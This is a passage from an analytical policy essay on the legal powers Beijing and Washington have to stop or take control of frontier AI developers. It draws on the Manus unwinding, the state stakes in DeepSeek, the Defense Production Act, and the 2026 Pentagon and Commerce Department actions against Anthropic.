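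In Britain, the prospect of lawsuits probably affected the procedure more than the outcome. The independent valuer and the right to appeal to a tribunal helped the government show that its scheme was fair, but they did not change the assumptions that made the shares worthless.

The AIG case suggests the opposite. In the days around the rescue, a lawyer at the firm advising the New York Fed wrote in an email that the government was on thin ice over the equity stake, and asked who was going to challenge it. The email later became evidence in a lawsuit by Starr, an AIG shareholder. Starr sued three years after the rescue, and the courts ultimately held that it had no right to bring the challenge.

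The threat of a lawsuit restrains officials only if they expect someone to sue. AIG's directors needed the government's money that night and could not risk a court fight. The steel companies had cash, lawyers and a business that could survive without the government, and they went to court within a day. A rich AI developer would be much closer to the steel companies' position, and Anthropic, one of the largest developers, sued the federal government in 2026.

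## How could Beijing take charge of an AI developer?

The statutes that let Chinese regulators take over Anbang and Baoshang cover only financial firms. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that trains some of China's most capable AI models, has no banking or insurance licence, so regulators could not use those statutes to send in a working group. To take charge of such a company, Chinese leaders would have to stretch a law written for another purpose, pass a new one, or get the company to request a working group itself, as HNA and Evergrande officially did.

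Existing laws give Chinese officials many ways to stop an AI developer from doing something, such as selling itself to a foreign buyer, but few ways to run the company.

### Requisition in war and emergencies

Article 13 of China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition citizens' private property in the public interest, in return for compensation. Expropriation transfers ownership, while requisition usually means temporary use. Officials need a more specific law to do either. The Civil Code covers the expropriation of land and buildings, but no general statute seems to set out how the state could expropriate a private technology company's shares.

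Two laws provide for requisition:

| | National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Emergency Response Law (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security | A natural disaster, accident, public health emergency or public security incident that does or may do serious harm |
| Who decides | The national legislature's Standing Committee declares mobilisation; local governments then requisition | Governments from county level upwards, and their departments |
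| What they can requisition | Civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other supplies, if state reserves cannot meet the need in time | Equipment, facilities, premises, vehicles and other property |
| Afterwards | They return the property and compensate for damage and direct losses | They return the property and pay fair compensation |

An AI crisis could meet the conditions of the Emergency Response Law. If a stolen model were disrupting hospitals or power stations, a city government could treat this as an accident or a public security incident and requisition the developer's data centre the same day. The city would not need permission from a judge or from Beijing.

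The city would then have the servers and any model weights stored on them, but not the company. The directors would keep their posts, the engineers could resign, and officials would need further orders to reach copies of the weights elsewhere. It is also unclear whether officials can requisition the weights themselves, because the Civil Code allows the requisition of movable and immovable property, and a computer file fits neither category well.

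Mobilisation would give the government more power. It could impose controls on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks, and require special working arrangements inside companies. It could also call up civilians to support the armed forces, relieve war damage and help keep order. Officials might argue that training a military model counts as support for the armed forces. These powers come closest to a legal basis for running a laboratory, but the Standing Committee would have to declare mobilisation, and other governments would probably see that as preparation for war.

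A new law would be less alarming. Since 2023 the Standing Committee has been able to pass a bill after a single reading in an emergency. It normally meets every two months but can hold extra sessions. Beijing could therefore create a power to take over technology companies within days, much as Britain did for British Steel.

### Powers to block and to inspect

Officials can use four other powers in peacetime, without asking a court first:

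| Power | Trigger | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | A foreign investment in defence, key technologies or another important sector may affect national security | Set conditions, ban the deal or order the parties to undo it |
| Cybersecurity review | A platform's handling of data, or an infrastructure operator's purchase of technology, may affect national security | Inspect the company and restrict its service |
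| Technology export control | Someone wants to transfer a listed technology abroad | Refuse a licence or ban the transfer |
| Exit ban | A citizen is a criminal suspect, or a ministry decides that the person's departure may endanger national security or interests | Keep the person in China |

A cybersecurity review can put officials inside a company. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, China's cyberspace regulator opened a review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. On 16 July, officials from seven agencies moved into the company's offices. The review ended a year later with a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It gave officials access to the company, but Didi's founders ran the business throughout.

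AI companies are already subject to similar inspections. Under rules from 2023, a developer must pass a security assessment before it launches a public chatbot or other service that could influence public opinion. Inspectors can ask the developer to explain its training data and algorithms, and it must give them technical help. Officials can therefore delay a launch and learn a lot about a model, but the rules do not let them choose what the developer trains next.

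### Meta's purchase of Manus

The closest precedent for Chinese action against an AI developer is the case of Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators celebrated the company as the next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). That summer, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations.

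Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought the AI startup Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Meta said that no Chinese owner would keep a stake and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the purchase complied with Chinese law. The ministry said that companies must follow Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers, overseas investment and cross-border acquisitions, according to AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus was in Singapore, beyond the reach of the Chinese authorities, but press reports in March said that they had barred its founders from leaving China.

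On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, banned the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons and did not mention the buyer, Meta. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

The order came from the office that handles security reviews of foreign investment. According to O'Melveny, the authorities probably chose the foreign investment rules over the other powers they had considered because those rules let them undo the deal and gave them wide discretion. Export controls and data rules do not let officials undo a change of ownership. Competition law does, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. This was the first time officials had used the foreign investment rules to reverse a completed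 deal.

The order's wording also helped Beijing act even though Manus was now a Singapore company. It banned foreign investment in the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity, which the lawyers saw as a way to reach the Chinese business behind the foreign company. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* pointed out that Meta had little to challenge because the order gave no reasons.

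### How the unwinding ended

The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Next Web, that Beijing gave the companies a preliminary deadline of several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state. It was unclear what those assets were, since Manus had closed its Chinese operations the year before.

Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

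On 11 August, Manus announced it was becoming independent again. It told some users it would delete any data they had generated since Meta's purchase and gave them until 23 August to copy it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The next day, 财新网's (Caixin's Chinese site) *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders were the buyers. If they paid the planned price, Meta got its money back and the reversal cost the Chinese state nothing.

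Manus's founders were back in charge by the start of September, though its ownership split was still unclear, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). In October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) described the company as competing in China again.

### Was four months slow?

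The order came 119 days after Meta's purchase, and Manus announced its independence 106 days after the order. By contrast, Chinese regulators gained control of Baoshang and Anbang within a day of announcing each takeover.

The first period is weak evidence of how fast Beijing can act in an emergency. The rules on foreign investment allow 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special one, which officials can extend. Without an extension, that is about five months in total, so the Manus decision took roughly as long as a difficult case normally would. Officials may also have spent time choosing between laws, or weighing the effect on relations with the United States. The order came less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing.

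But the authorities had a reason to hurry. Meta was absorbing Manus's staff and technology from December, and this became harder to reverse every week. The order could make Meta return the company and cut off its access to data, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned. If Beijing's aim was to keep the technology out of American hands, a decision in January would have achieved much more than one in April. As with Baoshang and the Tomorrow Group's firms, officials took much longer to decide than the law required.

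The second period was long because Beijing depended on others to carry out the order. It needed Meta to give up the company and private investors to buy it, since Chinese officials could not enter an office in Singapore and replace the managers. Meta probably complied partly because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and the founders had reason to cooperate while they could not leave China. A foreign buyer with no business or staff in China could have held out for longer.

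A developer in Beijing or Hangzhou would be easier for officials to reach. Still, the Manus order shows only that they can undo a sale. They never ran Manus, and the company went back to the founders they had kept in the country.

### Party committees and 1% stakes

The Chinese state also has people and money inside AI companies before any crisis begins. The Communist Party's constitution requires any organisation with at least three Party members to set up a Party branch or committee, and the Company Law requires companies to provide what that body needs to operate. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before managers make them, while in a private company its formal role is to guide and supervise the firm in following the law and Party policy. That role gives the Party a source of information and a way to apply pressure, but no legal right to give engineers orders.

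Special management shares give the state a formal vote. In April 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, a large AI developer that owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote that director but may be reluctant to defy an official representative.

The state also makes larger investments in AI through several funds. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the cyberspace regulator and the finance ministry set up, has invested in 100 companies. At least 36 of them work on AI, including six developers of large models, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). The newer National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has 60 billion yuan and can invest only in AI, bought a stake in DeepSeek in 2026.

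### What the state owns in DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised money from outsiders for the first time in June 2026. Earlier reports had suggested that the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead the round. Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The earlier reports were partly right about the source of the state's money, which came through an AI fund that got nearly all its capital from the Big Fund's third phase.

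A second and larger round followed in October:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Company's value afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| State AI fund's contribution | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |

China's company register is the best evidence for the size of the AI fund's stake. In July it showed that the fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The fund paid 1 billion yuan according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which cites the American news site The Information, or about 980 million according to 战投观察. The lower figure is exactly 0.28% of 350 billion yuan, DeepSeek's value before the round, so it may be an estimate based on the register. Either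 way, this investment accounts for all of the 2% that state investors contributed.

The fund's voting rights are less certain. The other outside investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Only the state fund was exempt, 凤凰网 reported. This is consistent with the register, which listed the fund as a direct shareholder, while Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the others held their 8.52% through a partnership formed in May. But the register does not record private voting agreements, so the exemption is known only from press reports.

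A 0.28% vote cannot overturn Liang's decisions. The exemption may matter more for access to information, because Chinese company law lets direct shareholders read meeting minutes and ask to inspect the accounts. None of the reports mentions a board seat or a veto, so this stake seems to give the state less power than its 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary.

State investors became much more important in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* described some of them as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, including the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the broker Citic Securities. These four each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The register again supports the report. It put China Mobile's share of the round at about 7.7%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple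 Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which is about 8.1 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan raised. However, Yicai's list of investors omits the AI fund, so the fund's second billion is less well documented than its first.

The investors in the second round hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through another partnership. If state investors supplied 27% of the money, their share is about 4.7% of the company, or roughly 5% including the AI fund's original stake. It is unclear whether the second-round investors also gave up their votes, but Liang would not need their support even if they kept them.

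DeepSeek's unusual structure protects Liang from his investors, but it could make a state takeover easier. The US government needed the agreement of a 12-member board to take over AIG, and later ran into problems with shareholders' votes. Liang alone appears to control enough votes to replace DeepSeek's managers. If officials persuaded or pressured him to hand over the company, they could legally take charge the same day. If he refused, detaining him would not transfer his votes to them, as Xiao Jianhua's case suggests. The state took over Xiao's remaining firms three and a half years after his detention.

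### Moonshot

The state may have more influence at Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. According to 战投观察, the AI fund led a financing round there that raised more than $3.5 billion. The lead investor usually negotiates the terms for the others, so the fund was better placed to ask for special rights than at DeepSeek, where the founder led the round.

In July 2026 Moonshot's Beijing company registered several new shareholders, including a fund backed by China's social security fund, according to 凤凰网's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). The company's registered capital rose from 1 million to about 1.52 million yuan, so the new capital makes up about a third of the total. Not all of it came from the state, and the size of each stake is unknown.

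### Controls on sending AI abroad

In July 2026 the Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, three of the country's leading developers, to discuss restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. The talks included unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Officials did not need a new law to hold these talks, and a developer that wants permission for its next launch has good reason to listen.

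The formal proposal that followed was milder. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they wanted to ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. The draft would ban the export of core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical information infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over that size, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026).

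A Chinese company that installed such a model on a foreign customer's computers could therefore need a licence. But foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry explicitly left these kinds of access out of the proposed controls. The draft also excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offers automatic licensing for some open-source exports.

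How much control Beijing would gain over a model by taking over its developer depends on whether the weights have left the country. If the model runs in China and foreigners only send it questions, officials can cut off access later. Once a company has published the weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have often done, neither the company nor the state can recall them. Taking over the developer would give Beijing no more control over those models than anyone else has.

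The ministry gave several reasons for the controls, including preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". It consulted the public until 15 November, but companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day the draft came out. The duty covered sales already under way and any change that gave a foreign company control of the technology. The ministry might now learn of a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus before it closes. It created this duty in a day, which suggests that the four months in the Manus case were a choice.

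### Stopping a laboratory and running one

If Chinese leaders learned that a developer in Hangzhou was about to finish training a dangerous model, they could probably use the powers described above to stop its release within hours. Regulators could refuse to approve the launch, the police could keep the founder and leading researchers in the country, and the city could requisition the data centre. The managers might well agree to all this after a phone call.

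If the leaders wanted the laboratory to finish the model for the state, they would need someone with authority to sign contracts, pay staff and buy compute. They would also need passwords, technical records, and researchers who knew why earlier training runs had failed. No peacetime law gives a working group these things at a technology company. At Baoshang, officials could hand daily operations to China Construction Bank, which already knew how to run a bank. The natural custodian for a leading AI developer would be one of its rivals, whose staff would have to learn an unfamiliar system and might want to keep what they learned.

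Beijing may well manage without such a law, because few Chinese executives would refuse a direct request from the country's leaders. Most would remember what happened to Wu Xiaohui and Xiao Jianhua. But Chinese officials have usually looked for a legal basis even when they held all the power. They cited the Insurance Law when they took over Anbang and considered several laws before acting on Manus. Banks, suppliers and foreign courts also need a legal basis to know whose signature is valid, and putting pressure on a founder doesn't give them one.

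Researchers may be the hardest part of an AI developer to control. An exit ban can keep engineers in China but cannot make them work well, and a laboratory whose best people had stopped trying would quickly fall behind. Officials might get more from the founder and staff by leaving them in place with new instructions, as at HNA and Evergrande. That would be quick, but the state would depend on people it did not fully trust for information about what the model could do.

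Control of DeepSeek would not give Beijing more chips either. 凤凰网 reported that during the four months of DeepSeek's second fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price of similar machines in most countries. US export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips caused the high prices. The state could move chips to DeepSeek from other Chinese companies, but this would slow those companies' work.

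## How could Washington take charge of an AI developer?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users. Less than four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to make the company supply Claude on the military's terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon tried to exclude it from government work instead.

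Washington can therefore stop an AI developer very quickly, as Beijing can. It is much less clear that Washington could run one, because the law the Pentagon threatened to use, the Defense Production Act, no longer lets the president take a company's property.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president direct orders and supplies. Title III lets the government lend to companies or buy from them to expand production. Title VII includes powers to demand information and block some corporate deals. Title II allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953, along with powers over wages,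 prices, labour disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Title I gives the president three powers:

- **Priority.** A company must fill the government's order before anyone else's. Anthropic would have to answer the Pentagon's requests to Claude before those of other customers.
- **Compelled acceptance.** A company must take on a government contract that it would have refused.
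- **Allocation.** The president decides who receives materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions.

Federal agencies regularly use the priority power, including for software. The law professor Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the other two powers are largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise.

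Allocation could give the president a good deal of influence over AI without interfering in a developer's management. An order to a cloud company might move data-centre capacity from one developer to another and so change how fast each could train its next model. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet that test easily. A model is harder to call scarce, because its developer can serve more customers as long as it has enough chips.

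The Biden administration had already applied the Defense Production Act to AI in a milder way, using Title VII to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump later rescinded the executive order that imposed this requirement.

### An Act with six days to run

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December through one clause in a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House of Representatives by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law took effect the next day. Congress does not appear to have renewed the Act again by 5 December.

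Another lapse of the Defense Production Act is quite possible, because Congress let it expire from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The 2025 lapse probably affected government contractors most widely by suspending the power to give orders priority, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A few sections of the Act never expire, including the one on reviewing foreign investment.

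A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to 2031 and limit Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, and the bill must start again if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. The new limit would make it harder to use Title I in a contract dispute, but it would hardly slow a president in a real AI crisis, because presidents can declare a national emergency in a day.

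### Could the Act force a company to make something new?

Lawyers disagree about whether Title I covers products that a company does not already sell. Some federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeal court, argues that Congress would have granted that power explicitly if it had meant to.

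The Commerce Department's regulations give Baker some support. A company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. The company's protection therefore depends on the government placing the order. Judges have also become reluctant to read vast powers into ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court recently relied on that principle to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

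The government's chances therefore depend on what it demands:

| Demand on Anthropic | Is this a new product? | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | No | Strong, since agencies do this regularly |
| Supply Claude without the contract's limits on its use | Disputed | Uncertain, though the broad wording on allocation helps |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions | Probably | Weaker, and open to a free-speech challenge |
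| Let officials run the company | It is not a product | None since the requisition title lapsed |

On the second demand, the government could argue that Claude would be the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the power to set conditions on allocation strengthens the government's argument. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, did not consider either side's case "a slam dunk".

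Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act defines services to include developing critical technology. The nearest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of these requests. But the FBI relied on an old procedural law, so the government would have a firmer basis under the Act. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech and that the government cannot force it to change them.

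Refusing such an order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to halt the order temporarily. Judges can sometimes do this within days. Even if the government won, Anthropic's researchers would still have to do the retraining, and officials would struggle to tell whether they were working slowly or the work was difficult.

### The Pentagon's three-day deadline

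American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides began to negotiate over a new military AI platform, and the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), in the lawsuit that followed.

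On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

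Rozenshtein noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too risky for the government to use and the other that it was too important to do without. But a threat can work even when its legal basis is doubtful. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, without citing a law, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced, also without citing a law, that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

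Anthropic had more room to refuse than AIG's directors, whose company had about a day's cash left. The Pentagon was a large customer but not Anthropic's last source of money, so Anthropic could choose to lose that business. Hegseth's wider ban was more dangerous because it threatened Anthropic's sales to everyone else.

### Two designations in two courts

On 3 March, a week after the meeting, Hegseth signed two letters designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under separate laws. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Congress had created the power in one of these laws to guard against sabotage by adversaries, and the Pentagon had never used it against an American company. Anthropic received the letters on 4 March and challenged them in different courts:

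| | Designation under Title 10, section 3252 | Designation under Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked it | 8 April: the judges left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: upheld, 2–1 |
| Expected next step | An appeal by the government | Anthropic was considering further review |

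In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier. But the Pentagon had gone much further, and she concluded that it was probably punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids. Officials had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had not explained why milder measures would fail. Lin's injunction covered the designation and Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It took effect on 2 April, and the government appealed the same day.

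At the hearing before the injunction, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, which he announced on social media, had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The ban still hurt the company before a judge had ruled on it. Within days of the announcements, Anthropic saw delays to deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute.

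The appeals court in Washington, however, left the designation in place on 8 April. Its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the government's security interests. They also sped up the case because Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

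Lin's August ruling made her earlier findings final. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a possible saboteur, and found this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Four weeks later, the Washington court found "ample support" for the other designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

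The rulings conflict in spirit, but both can stand because they concern different laws. After the September decision, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It could not use the designation to stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere, as its lawyers had conceded in March.

The dispute gave the Pentagon no say over Anthropic's staff or its next model, but the Pentagon did have copies of the current one. Defence contractors run Claude on classified systems with no outside connection. Anthropic said it could not alter or shut down those copies, and the Pentagon did not contradict this. A government with such copies can keep using a model for some time without its developer's help, although in a rapid takeoff they could be out of date within weeks.

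### The Commerce Department's letter

The Commerce Department's action in June was much quicker and had a wider effect. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter under US export controls, at short notice and without a review by other agencies. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models from all users, including Americans. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

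Export controls can also affect an AI developer's domestic customers. They require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, and can also apply when a foreigner receives controlled technology inside the United States. If a restriction covers foreign users, a developer that cannot reliably tell them apart from Americans may have to switch the model off for everyone. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

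A company has few ways to fight such a letter in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually use to ask judges to cancel unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. Anthropic based several of its arguments against the Pentagon on the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could probably still argue that an export-control letter violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, but not merely that officials had failed to think the decision through.

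Anthropic might not have won in time anyway. The restriction lasted 18 days, and Lin, who moved quickly, took 23 days from the date of the designations to block one of them. Losing 18 days of sales of its best products is expensive for a developer whose lead over its rivals may last only a few months, and a favourable ruling afterwards would not recover those sales.

The letter also made an executive order from the same month look less voluntary. Trump's order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that developers now need permission in practice. The Information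 reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders cannot easily tell what a developer must do to avoid a similar letter.

Through a law about exports, American officials have arrived at much the same power to hold up a launch that Chinese regulators have.

### No tested way to run a developer

Suppose the president wanted Anthropic to finish a powerful model under government direction. The government could use an export-control letter to keep the model from the public, but not to make anyone train it. It could use a priority order to demand the finished model, if the courts accepted that Anthropic had to make it, but Amodei and the existing managers would still run the project. Neither measure would let officials dismiss Amodei, sign contracts for the company or instruct its engineers.

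Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which dates from 1948, comes closer to allowing a takeover. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that the armed forces need. If a company refuses, the government can take possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. President Truman did not use this law when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

Applying the seizure statute to an AI developer would raise several problems. It covers only articles that Congress has authorised buying exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, and most frontier models are commercial products. A court would also have to decide whether model weights are "articles or materials" and whether a research laboratory is a plant. If the developer rented its compute, seizing its plant would not give the government the machines. The government would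 have a statutory argument, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills, but it would be making that argument for the first time.

The quickest route might be the one the Federal Reserve took with AIG in 2008, when it offered the company cash it badly needed and asked for control in return. For an AI developer, the government could offer to lift an export restriction instead. A company that had just lost its two best products might accept a government-appointed director or let officials supervise its training runs, and its board could agree overnight.

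Such a deal would be quick but could easily break down. Anthropic gave up a large government contract rather than change two clauses, and it sued within a week of receiving the designations. Its researchers could also resign, and the United States has no close equivalent of China's exit bans to keep them in the country. The government would have to persuade many of them to stay, probably with help from the managers it had just pressured.

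Congress could settle the legal question by passing a takeover law for AI developers, as the British Parliament did for British Steel in a single day. American procedure makes this harder, since both houses must agree, the president must sign, and a minority can delay most bills in the Senate. But Congress has moved fast in emergencies, as when it approved the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

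### Buying a stake

The government could also become a shareholder. The chipmaker Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would acquire about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants already promised to Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Two months earlier, it had obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The share lets the government veto decisions such as moving US Steel's headquarters.

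A stake in an AI developer like the government's share in US Steel would give officials information and perhaps a veto, much like a special management share in China. But the US Steel share was easier to obtain because the company's sale to a foreign buyer needed the government's approval. An AI developer with no foreign buyer would not need to offer anything.

The DPA Modernization Act would set conditions for using Defense Production Act money to buy shares. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in such funding for 2027, a large sum by the Defense Production Act's standards. Most of that is for other things, including minerals, chemicals and missiles. A 10% stake in an AI developer worth $500 billion would cost $50 billion, more than the whole request.

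### What Congress might change

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
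- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

These bills would give the government a firmer legal basis for stopping a developer, since officials would no longer have to rely on a law about exports. The evaluators could matter even more, because they would give officials their own source of information inside a developer before a crisis. That might shorten the warning period, although Chinese officials still spent eight months inside Anbang before taking it over.

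Amodei asked for many of the same things in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He went further by proposing that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Officials would then have guaranteed time to study the model and decide what to do, which none of the governments in the earlier cases had.

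David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Critics can point to a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have restrained officials much more than export-control law does, and safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

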